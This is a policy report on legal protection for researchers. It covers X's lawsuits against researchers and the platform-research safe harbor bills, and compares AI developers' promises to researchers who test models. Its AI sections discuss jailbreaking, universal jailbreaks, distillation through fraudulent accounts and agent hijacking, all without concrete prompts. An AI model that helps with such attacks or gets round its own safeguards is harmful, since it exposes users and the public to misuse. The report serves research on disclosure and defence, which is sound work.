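| Who cannot bring a case over the collection | Anyone, including prosecutors | The platform and its owner or operator |
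| Computer misuse | No criminal liability | Collection that meets the conditions is not unauthorised access |
| What counts as public | Includes posts behind a login; the FTC defines the rest | Includes posts behind a login; excludes posts limited to a specific audience, biometric and genetic data, obscene images, and intimate images known to be non-consensual |
| Who writes the detailed rules | The FTC | The Secretary of Commerce |
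| Government and the data | Researchers may not provide the data to government | Government may not force researchers to hand over data about an individual for an investigation of that person |

The amendment lets users sue over the collection of their posts, which is fairer to them but leaves researchers less protected. Its clause on computer misuse still helps researchers against prosecutors. Its clause on government data is better than the Institute's because it protects users from having the police seize a researcher's files and doesn't expressly ban researchers from giving evidence to a regulator. Its list of methods includes accounts designed to observe what a platform recommends to minors, so the dieting study would fit well.

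The Secretary of Commerce would write the rules but could not redefine "journalism" or "matters of public concern". The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, so without this limit an administration that disliked a group of researchers could change the definitions to exclude them from the law's protection.

The version introduced in December 2025 also bars only lawsuits by platforms, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. It covers platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. It would apparently not protect a researcher who studied a small extremist forum, although she may have more reason to fear the forum's owner than Facebook's.

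As of September 2026, the bill had not left the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The bill has had sponsors from both parties each time it has been introduced since 2021, and endorsements for the latest version range from Mozilla to the American Psychological Association, but it has not reached a vote of the full Senate.

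### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Without a statute, researchers depend on whatever defences a court will accept. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023. The nonprofit had used a scraping tool to collect posts from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company, then called Twitter, and estimated that the accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had also searched X's posts for other publications through Brandwatch, a commercial analysis service. X alleged that CCDH, which was not a Brandwatch customer, had borrowed the European Climate Foundation's login.

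X claimed breach of contract over the scraping. It also claimed that using the borrowed login was unauthorised access under the CFAA and interfered with its contract with Brandwatch. It asked for at least "tens of millions of dollars" for advertising revenue it said it had lost because of the reports. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

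In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed all of *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He dismissed the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute. (A SLAPP is a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", brought to silence a critic.) The statute lets a defendant have a claim struck out early if it arises from speech on a public issue, unless the plaintiff shows that the claim will probably succeed. Breyer held that gathering data for a report is newsgathering, so the statute applied even if CCDH had gathered the data improperly.

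X then had to show that it would probably win, and it failed on damages. Its lawyers conceded that it had alleged no loss from the scraping alone. The loss came from CCDH's report, and contract law does not normally compensate for harm to reputation. Breyer also found that when CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, it could not have foreseen that Musk would take over, bring back banned accounts and lose advertisers when someone wrote about that decision.

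The ruling gives other researchers less protection than its language suggests. In the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), civil liberties groups had argued that enforcing a scraping ban against researchers like CCDH would violate California's public policy. Breyer did not need to decide that question, so the ban may still be valid. His point about 2019 would not help a researcher who opens an account today to expose X's failures, since she can foresee what her report might cost X. X's later terms also set a fixed charge for large-scale scraping, which lets X claim money without proving a loss. Breyer also rejected CCDH's argument that the case should end because it would crush a small organisation. He wrote that the law does not stop big companies from suing small nonprofits if the suit is otherwise sound.

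X appealed. Its lawyers argued that the judge had turned an ordinary contract and tort case into a free speech case (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges sounded sceptical of X. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. No decision had been reported by early December. If the court agrees with Breyer, his reasoning on damages could become binding in California, where most large platforms and AI developers are based.

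The Knight Institute's bill would have given CCDH a direct defense against the scraping claim. It would probably not have covered the Brandwatch login, because Brandwatch is an analysis service separate from the platform, and borrowing a customer's password is not one of the three methods the bill lists.

### X against Media Matters

In November 2023, X sued Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, in a federal court in Texas. Media Matters had reported that ads for major brands appeared next to neo-Nazi posts. X accused it of manufacturing the pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and big advertisers and refreshing the page until the ads appeared. X sued for interference with its advertising contracts and for business disparagement, which means harming a company by publishing false statements about its business.

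Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024), which is openly hostile to both the suit and the judge, called the decision itself a victory for Musk. The litigation since then supports that view. The parties fought over whether Musk had to testify and whether the case belonged in California. O'Connor refused to move it in May 2025, and in July an appeals court told him to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). In April 2026 a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

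X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge had blocked these suits, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. By then Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters* reported that O'Connor ordered X to produce extremist posts it had since deleted, along with internal messages about them, by 31 August 2026. Media Matters wants to use this material to show that X knew what those accounts were posting.

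The two nonprofits fared differently partly because of where X sued. Federal courts in California apply the state's anti-SLAPP statute, which also makes a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's lawyers. Texas has a similar statute, but the federal appeals court there has ruled that it does not apply in federal court. In November 2024 X changed its terms to send disputes with users to courts in Texas. A researcher with a current account who was sued by X would therefore probably fare more like Media Matters than CCDH.

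The claims also differed. X accused Media Matters of giving a false picture of what users see, which is a legitimate reason to sue if the accusation is true. The Institute's bill would protect the use of a research account to collect the screenshots, but not what Media Matters then said about them. No research safe harbor should protect a knowingly false report. But since a platform can always allege falsehood, a safe harbor limited to data collection leaves researchers exposed to the most expensive kind of lawsuit. Anti-SLAPP protection in federal court would help them more in those lawsuits.

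### X against Bright Data

X also sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites and sells the data and scraping tools. Bright Data had already won a case against Meta in January 2024, when a judge held that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public data while logged out. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's entire complaint but allowed X to file an amended one.

Alsup threw out X's claims for two main reasons. X's claim about how Bright Data got access failed because X had not alleged that the access caused any damage, as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* explains. The claims about copying and selling posts failed because they conflicted with copyright law. Users own the copyright in their posts, and X only has a licence to use them. If X could use its terms to stop everyone else from copying those posts, it would have a power that Congress gave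 to authors and could forbid copying that copyright law allows as fair use.

This argument, called conflict preemption, depends on whether enforcing the contract would undermine federal policy, unlike the defence under Section 301 of the Copyright Act. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this the right question and notes that the argument avoids a series of Ninth Circuit rulings against the Section 301 defence in contract cases. Very few courts have used conflict preemption this way.

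Another judge in the same federal district has since reached the opposite conclusion. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. The judge held that copyright law did not override Reddit's contract and tort claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*. Neither ruling binds other judges, so a researcher who copies public posts has a reasonable defence, but it might not succeed. The defence is of little use to a researcher who creates false accounts, because a ban on false accounts does not restrict copying.

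Bright Data would not qualify for the Institute's safe harbor, since it collects data to sell it. It could also afford to defend itself against two of the largest platforms. Researchers benefit from the resulting rulings, but the law on public-interest research then depends on which data brokers get sued, which is a poor system.

### How researchers reacted to X

The best-known figures on the effect of X's policies come from a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access, conducted for Reuters in September 2023. The 167 academics and civil society researchers surveyed reported 104 disrupted studies, of which 30 were cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had switched to a different platform. Another 47 studies were continuing. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

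The lost research had two possible causes. X had sued CCDH only weeks before the survey, and in February 2023 it had announced that it would end free academic access to its API, through which researchers could download millions of posts a month. Paid access on a similar scale cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, and researchers who could not afford it had to stop even if they had no fear of being sued. The survey's totals don't separate the two causes. They are also connected, because scraping was the obvious alternative once the API became too expensive, and X was suing people for scraping.

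People whose projects had collapsed had more reason to answer the survey, and the coalition was most likely to reach researchers who already cared about access. The survey is therefore good evidence that X's changes disrupted at least a hundred studies, but not of what share of all research on X they affected. Still, unlike the informal conversations about AI testing that Longpre and colleagues collected, the survey counted projects, including abandoned ones.

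A safe harbor would have helped the researchers who were willing to scrape but afraid to. It would not have reopened the API.

### The protection that bug hunters already have

Social media companies have long given security researchers protections that they refuse to give researchers who study their platforms. Facebook has paid outsiders for reports of security flaws since 2011. It promises not to sue them, or ask the police to investigate them, over the reports if they follow its rules. It also lets them create test accounts that cannot interact with ordinary users. TikTok makes a similar promise through HackerOne.

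These promises cover security flaws, such as a way to read a stranger's private messages, but not most of what platform researchers study. An algorithm that shows job ads mainly to men, or recommends dieting videos to children, may be working as its engineers designed it, so there is no security flaw to report. The New York University researchers found that political ads were missing from Facebook's records, but this flaw did not let anyone break in. In 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, extended its rewards to people who report ways of scraping the site. The programme therefore treats scraping, which platform researchers use to collect data, as a problem to be reported.

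Facebook's test accounts are of little use to platform researchers either, because they are kept apart from the public. A study of how Facebook treats different users needs data from many real users or from accounts that Facebook's systems treat as real.

Facebook's claim that it could not tell good faith from bad is therefore only partly convincing. It accepted security testing on the condition that testers avoid other people's data, report flaws to the company privately and give it time to fix them. Platform research involves other people's data more often, which justifies stricter privacy rules. But platform researchers also publish findings that may embarrass a company or drive away advertisers, so it has much less reason to invite their work voluntarily than security testing. That is why the Institute turned to Congress after Facebook refused.

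## How far does the social media proposal carry over to AI models?

The reasons for protecting research on social media apply about equally well to research on AI, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's draft bill would need different wording to cover it. A chatbot is not a "platform" as the bill defines the term, and its answers are not clearly among the information that researchers may collect. Redrafting could fix both problems. The bill also has no rules for handling findings that are dangerous in themselves, and such rules would have to come from computer security.

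Longpre and colleagues modelled their AI safe harbor partly on the Institute's proposal. "We tried to learn as much as we could from this past effort," Shayne Longpre said in VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also compares AI services to social media. It argues that both influence the behaviour of millions of people through their algorithms, so the companies should share data with researchers. That influence is a good reason to want outside research on both, but researchers study AI models and social media differently.

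### How the two settings differ

| | Social media | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Many posts are public | Only the user and the company see a conversation |
| Accounts | Optional for some research | Almost always necessary |
| Main risk to others | Exposing users' personal data | Misuse of what the test reveals |
| Method | Mostly observing what the service shows | Mostly provoking answers |
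| Computing cost | Very low for each page viewed | Higher, because the model computes every answer |

AI testing can't show everything that platform research can, because people's conversations with chatbots are private. Researchers can scrape a social network to see what people posted, but prompting a chatbot shows them only how it answers their own questions, not how many other people ask similar ones. Longpre told VentureBeat that outsiders have essentially no information about how people use AI systems. Users could donate their chat histories, and the Institute's bill already protects donated data from platforms.

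Social media researchers, like AI researchers, sometimes provoke the systems they study. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2016 investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica bought a Facebook housing ad that excluded people with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. This tested whether Facebook would accept something it should have refused, much as researchers test a chatbot's safeguards. Companies in both fields respond to these tests in similar ways. X accused Media Matters of manufacturing the ad pairings it reported, and OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of using deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. A careful study in either field therefore reports how much effort the tester needed to produce the result.

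### Ten thousand prompts under the Knight bill

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a commercial chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in crisis. She uses a script to send it 10,000 prompts, has experts grade the answers, and publishes the rates. She needs a large sample because dangerous answers may be rare. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 answers could easily contain no dangerous ones or five, while a sample of 10,000 will usually give a rate between 1.7% and 2.3%.

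McBain and colleagues ran a study of nearly this size in October 2024. They asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, which experts had sorted by risk, 100 times each, and got 9,000 responses. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that all three declined to answer the highest-risk questions. ChatGPT answered questions in the next-highest risk category, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The researchers reached ChatGPT through Microsoft's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's, so a safe harbor that bound only OpenAI and Anthropic would have left the cloud companies free to object.

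Much of the Institute's bill applies to the 10,000-prompt study without changes. The researcher wants to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and her script is a form of automated collection. She can't mislead other users, because none take part. An account she opens and uses only for the study counts as a research account. If she uses her laboratory's regular account, the rule on automated collection can still cover her.

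The bill defines a platform as a service that "facilitates public interactions between two or more users". A chatbot user talks privately to a program, so a study of a chatbot falls outside the bill. Coverage would be inconsistent for chatbots that are also available on social media. Grok, for example, answers questions in public posts on X, so the bill might protect someone who tests it there but not someone who sends the same prompts through Grok's own app.

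The European Union has had a similar problem with its Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that composes answers instead of listing links can still be a search engine under the Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). But many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately (2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

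OpenAI's duties start in January 2027. Vetted researchers will be able to request data for studies of systemic risks, and others will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That may not be much, since conversations are private. The right to data also doesn't include permission to jailbreak the model.

**"Covered information."** Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question, but the answer a researcher gets didn't exist until she asked, so it is hard to call that answer publicly available. The FTC could fix this without Congress by using its power to add other kinds of information to the definition, since collecting a researcher's own conversations rarely burdens users' privacy. Only Congress could change the definition of "platform".

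If covered information included a model's answers, the bill's bar on criminal charges might protect someone who used an image generator to produce sexual images of children. A redraft should bar only claims and charges that depend on the company's terms, its permission or its technical locks, and leave the laws on illegal content in force.

**Reporting a flaw.** The bill lets researchers use their data only to inform the public, so a tester who found a reliable way around a chatbot's safeguards would arguably lose her protection if she did the responsible thing and privately told the developer. The ban on giving data to the government would also stop her from warning a public agency about a model that helps people make weapons.

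**The burden on the service.** Ten thousand prompts spread over a few days would not materially burden a large chatbot, but the developer still has to pay for the computing. If the researcher uses the paid programming interface, she covers that cost herself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) and $40 per million output tokens. With 1,000 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer, the study would cost $280. If the model also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic charged for them as output, she would owe another $2,000. Most laboratories could afford this, so it would be fair to require researchers to pay the normal price.

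These changes would adapt the bill to AI testing:

| The Institute's bill | Redraft for AI testing |
|---|---|
| "Platform" | Add services that let the public use an AI model over the internet, including those run by a cloud company |
| "Covered information" | Add the answers and refusals that the project's own prompts produce |
| "Collecting" | Change to "eliciting or collecting", including by getting past content filters but not by entering another customer's account |
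| No civil or criminal liability | Limit this to contract, unauthorised access and technical locks |
| Use only to inform the public | Also allow reports to affected companies and to organisations that coordinate fixes |
| No data for the government | Allow reports of flaws, but keep the ban for data about identifiable users |
| Privacy of the platform's users | Protect anyone whose personal data appears in an answer |
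| No material burden | Add a duty to pay the service's normal price |
| No rule on delaying publication | Require a private report of serious flaws, and a delay before publishing the prompts that exploit them |

### What platform research and security research each supply

AI safety testing resembles platform research in its purpose and security research in its method. A researcher who tests a model with 10,000 prompts wants the public to know how a widely used product behaves, just as someone who studies which dieting videos a platform recommends to teenagers does. But AI testers often have to attack the product to find out, and they may produce something that others could misuse, which is a familiar problem in security research.

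The Institute's proposal gives a reason to protect research that the company does not want. It covers any matter of public concern, which includes studies of racial bias as well as studies of dangerous advice. It has no rules on warning the company before publication because platform research rarely needs them. For example, a study that reports the share of dieting videos in a teenager's feed gives an attacker nothing to use.

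Security research has the missing rules, and companies are used to following them. It also has the Justice Department's charging policy and voluntary safe harbors. HackerOne has adapted its safe harbor to AI, but a company that doesn't want to be tested can decline to adopt it.

Security rules are also designed for specific flaws that the owner can fix. A 2% rate of dangerous advice is not such a flaw. The developer may consider it acceptable, or reduce it to 1% in the next version. Making the researcher wait for a fix would keep the figure from people using the chatbot now. She should be free to publish the rates immediately, and should have to delay publishing only the prompts that defeat the safeguards.

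Writers sometimes confuse the two precedents. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting AI flaws, cites the Institute's paper in support of legal protection for security research, although the paper is about journalism and research on social media. Lawmakers who made this mistake might copy only the security rules, which would protect a researcher who jailbreaks a model but not one whose study embarrasses the developer without revealing a security flaw.

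### The dispute over the analogy

The main argument against the analogy is that publishing an AI flaw can help attackers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give strong evidence for this, although both work in AI safety and want more outside testing. They cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with explosives and planning attacks. They also describe research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. So published techniques are useful to attackers, who can also combine them without needing further publications.

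Supporters of a safe harbor reply that terms of service don't stop such people anyway. The researchers who proposed the AI safe harbor warned in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that when companies restrict testing, honest researchers avoid testing the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. Longpre and colleagues add that a safe harbor protects only people who can later show that they followed its rules, so a criminal gains nothing from it.

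Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) supports the first point. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, in breach of its terms. But this shows only that the terms failed to deter three determined companies. Nobody can count the less determined people, or the researchers, who stayed away.

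A promise not to sue honest researchers is less likely to help criminals than a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. A criminal who works abroad under a false name has little reason to fear a contract claim, so a promise not to sue gives them almost nothing. But replacing blocked accounts takes time and money, so a promise not to suspend accounts could help a criminal who passes as a researcher. That promise therefore needs some way of checking who is asking for protection.

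### Would a delay before publication be enough?

Criminals can also learn from an honest researcher's paper, and judging the researcher's conduct afterwards doesn't prevent this. Conditions on disclosure can help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms but the full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential. They also want an independent clearing house to receive reports, assess their severity and alert every affected developer at once. *FLARE-AI*, an early step in that direction, can pass reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

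Google has objected that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, the usual 90-day delay before publication could end before the weakness is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right about different flaws, so a fixed delay suits some cases better than others. A regulator or clearing house could extend the delay for a severe flaw, but the developer should not be able to extend it alone, because it could then suppress the finding indefinitely.

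The embargo should also start when the researcher sends her report, not when the developer replies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced, among other things, clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated response.

For models with downloadable weights, delaying publication of a flaw achieves less because the developer can't repair copies that people already have. But anyone with a copy can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so a published jailbreak adds less to what an attacker can do.

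### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also object that a right to send thousands of prompts would help competitors copy their models. The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying generated more than 16 million exchanges, about 1,600 times the 10,000 that the researcher would generate. But they averaged fewer than 700 per account, so a developer that looked only at the volume from each account would find the researcher more suspicious than the accused companies.

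Even a small dataset can help someone copy a model. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained the chatbot Alpaca on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model. But the Institute's bill already excludes anyone who trains a competing product on the data. A researcher can reduce the remaining risk by publishing the rates she measured and a sample of the answers, and giving the full set only to people who want to check her work. The risk of copying therefore justifies limits on reusing the data, but not a ban on testing.

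Congress could make the problem worse by treating every breach of a developer's terms as a sign of copying. In April 2026 a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of entities responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill's text calls model training that follows the owner's terms "a legitimate research method". The bill targets foreign copiers, so it poses little risk to an American who only measures a chatbot's answers. But if later laws used the same test, research that the owner's terms forbid would not count as legitimate.

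The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warned that badly drafted rules against copying could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants it changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A research safe harbor should state that a protected test does not count as model extraction.

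### When the answer itself is dangerous

Rules on publication come too late for some tests. If a model gives a tester a workable design for a biological weapon, she has the design even if she never publishes it. Her notes could be stolen, or she could be less trustworthy than she seemed. This risk has no real equivalent in platform research, because the public posts it collects already exist and other people can usually see them.

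This objection is valid, but it applies to a small part of AI testing. Most studies of bias, false statements or bad medical advice produce nothing that would help someone kill large numbers of people. Even when the subject is weapons, a tester can learn a lot by recording whether the model refuses, and can stop once it has clearly started to help. But to find out whether the model's instructions would work, someone has to obtain them in full and show them to an expert. A safe harbor open to everyone should exclude that step and leave it to testers who are approved in advance and store the results securely.

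## What have AI developers and bug bounty companies promised researchers?

Of six leading AI developers, only OpenAI publicly promises legal protection to anyone who follows its rules while studying how its models behave. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft protect people who look for security holes, while the bounty rules on Google's and xAI's own websites contain no promise not to sue. HackerOne has offered companies a standard promise for AI research since January 2026, but there is no public evidence that a leading developer has adopted it. Such promises probably bind the companies that make them, but several companies have kept so much discretion that a researcher would struggle to prove they had broken their promises.

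### The four commitments proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues drafted a text that a company could add to its vulnerability disclosure policy. It opens with a general promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the policy. Four specific commitments come after it:

- The company will make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) over the bypassing of technical locks on the services the policy covers.
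- It considers the research authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws.
- It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for the purpose of that research.
- If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, it will take steps to make her good faith known.

The word "threaten" in the opening promise matters because a lawyer's letter is often enough to stop a project. Facebook never sued the New York University researchers behind Ad Observer, but it demanded that they shut the tool down. A promise that covered only lawsuits would allow such a demand.

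A small flaw in the draft is that its authorisation clause refers to "your security research", although the proposal is meant to protect research on any unwanted behaviour. A company that copied the clause unchanged could argue that it had authorised only security research.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or violating anyone's privacy. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period after the report, usually 90 days, and could then publish them even if the company had not fixed the flaw.

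A researcher who comes across other people's data would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. That rule is sensible for a break-in to a computer system, but a study of how often a model repeats private telephone numbers would have to end at the first number. A researcher planning such a study would need a written exception.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor, published in January 2026, contains much the same commitments, and its customers can adopt it without drafting their own text. The adopting company declares good-faith AI research authorised and exempts it from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". It promises not to sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith, provided that she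 asks and it has the information.

The promise not to report a researcher improves on the 2024 draft, under which a company could arguably have called the police without breaking its promise. But HackerOne's statement does not mention threats.

HackerOne's definition of good faith extends to an "unintended outcome", so a study of racial bias fits it easily. The definition less clearly covers harm that the developer intended or accepted. If a company designs a companion chatbot to discourage lonely users from logging off, and it does so, the company intended that outcome. The researcher would have to argue that the design itself is a flaw.

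The promises apply to research that is "reported to us while this program is active". If a company closes its programme after a researcher finishes testing but before she sends her report, the wording does not cover her work. A researcher who sends 10,000 prompts and gets only safe answers has no flaw to report, but she should still send the company her results to keep the protection.

**Excluded conduct.** HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith: withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying or reverse engineering the system to build a competing product. The last example covers only competing products, so training a small filter on a chatbot's answers to recognise dangerous ones would probably still count as good faith. Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid such training without permission.

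The statement covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can therefore authorise tests of nearly the whole product, while one that rents a model from a supplier can authorise tests only of its own part. Adopting the statement doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so researchers still have to check that the programme lists the chatbot they want to test.

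HackerOne's guidance adds two useful principles. A company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should refer to best practice. But these principles are not in the statement that companies adopt, so a researcher might not be able to hold a company to them. The statement also sets no rule on publication, which leaves that to each company's programme.

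HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for security research by default in every new programme, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their programme page, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch it off. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, and neither replied before publication.

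Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne, dated May 2026, contains its own, narrower promise. In HackerOne's record of that policy, the fields for the AI safe harbor and the older security safe harbor are both empty, so the blank AI field is only weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't adopted the AI safe harbor. OpenAI uses a rival platform, Bugcrowd, and Google, Meta and Microsoft take reports through their own websites.

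### What six developers promise now

The table uses the most recent version available of each company's main security bounty rules, supplemented by its other programmes.

| Developer and date of rules | Does the legal promise cover model behaviour? | Who judges good faith? | When may the researcher publish? | Is access by invitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Yes, but without a reward | Published rules define it | When OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days | Only for special jailbreak campaigns |
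| Anthropic, May 2026 | No, security holes only | Anthropic, at its "final and sole discretion" | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Only for the jailbreak bounty |
| Google, February 2025 | No promise not to sue | Not stated | After reasonable notice | No |
| Meta, May 2026 | Only privacy and security flaws | Meta, in its "sole discretion" | After a reasonable time | No, with one exception unrelated to chatbots |
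| Microsoft, November 2026 | Probably not | Microsoft, which reserves the "sole right" | In outline after the fix, in detail 30 days later | No |
| xAI, February 2026 | No promise not to sue | Not stated | Not stated | No for security; wider model access for selected users |

OpenAI calls jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" for its security bounty because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. But in the same rules, it promises safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the policy. This probably means that a jailbreak earns no money but doesn't expose the researcher to a lawsuit from OpenAI. The current wording is broader than the early 2024 version, which referred to "academic model safety research".

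OpenAI's usage policy of November 2026 makes a researcher's legal position less certain, because it bans "unsolicited safety testing" and mentions no exception for people who follow the bounty rules. By their own terms, the bounty rules override any agreement that conflicts with them. A researcher who follows them therefore has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply to her, but OpenAI could settle the question by adding one sentence to the usage policy.

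Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers. Anthropic still invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. A researcher who does so sends Anthropic proof that she broke its usage policy. A lawsuit against her would look absurd, and a court might well find that Anthropic had encouraged her conduct, but she would have no written promise to rely on.

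Meta accepts reports about its language models only if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. It therefore covers a researcher who makes the model repeat someone's address, but not one who makes it praise a terrorist group.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also excludes harmful content, attempts to reveal the chatbot's hidden instructions, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Researchers can still report harmful content through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm". Microsoft's legal promise covers "security research" under the bounty terms, but the company doesn't make clear whether it extends to those reports.

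Google tells researchers that their testing "must not violate any law" but doesn't promise to treat it as lawful. Its invitation to test is still evidence of permission, because Google warns researchers only that it can't authorise tests of other companies' systems. xAI, now called SpaceXSI, sends security researchers to its programme on HackerOne and gives a separate email address for reporting jailbreaks. It says people take part in the bounty at their own risk.

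Smaller companies offer even less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the policies that addressed each kind of problem, 91% accepted reports of ordinary security flaws, such as those that expose other people's data, but only 45% accepted reports of harmful output and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

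Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content, which the policies are least likely to cover. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the policies and the incidents, because journalists and members of the public notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a stolen model. It still shows that the policies leave out many of the failures people encounter.

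### Refusing to pay and refusing to protect

The companies have good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and that there may be infinitely many. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, which doesn't work if nobody can tell whether a flaw is new. In the programme's first year, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI, made fixes in response to about one in six, and paid over $50,000.

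None of these reasons justifies keeping the right to sue. A promise not to sue costs the same whether ten people or ten thousand report similar jailbreaks, and the company doesn't have to decide who reported one first. OpenAI's rules show that a company can refuse to pay a reward and still promise not to sue. The other developers could do the same without changing their bounty budgets.

SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, pays up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that aren't conventional security holes. It pays for text that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, and for ways to evade account bans, but it too excludes jailbreaks.

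### Sole discretion and silence

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that the company should not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both claimed that discretion then, and both still do. Anthropic repeated the phrase "final and sole discretion" in its May 2026 bounty policy.

Anthropic presumes good faith if a researcher meets a list of conditions, some of which are hard for an academic to meet. She must test for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic, which excludes anyone who also wants to write a paper. She may not keep any data she collects, even though she needs it to prove her findings. Another condition excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions, whatever their motives.

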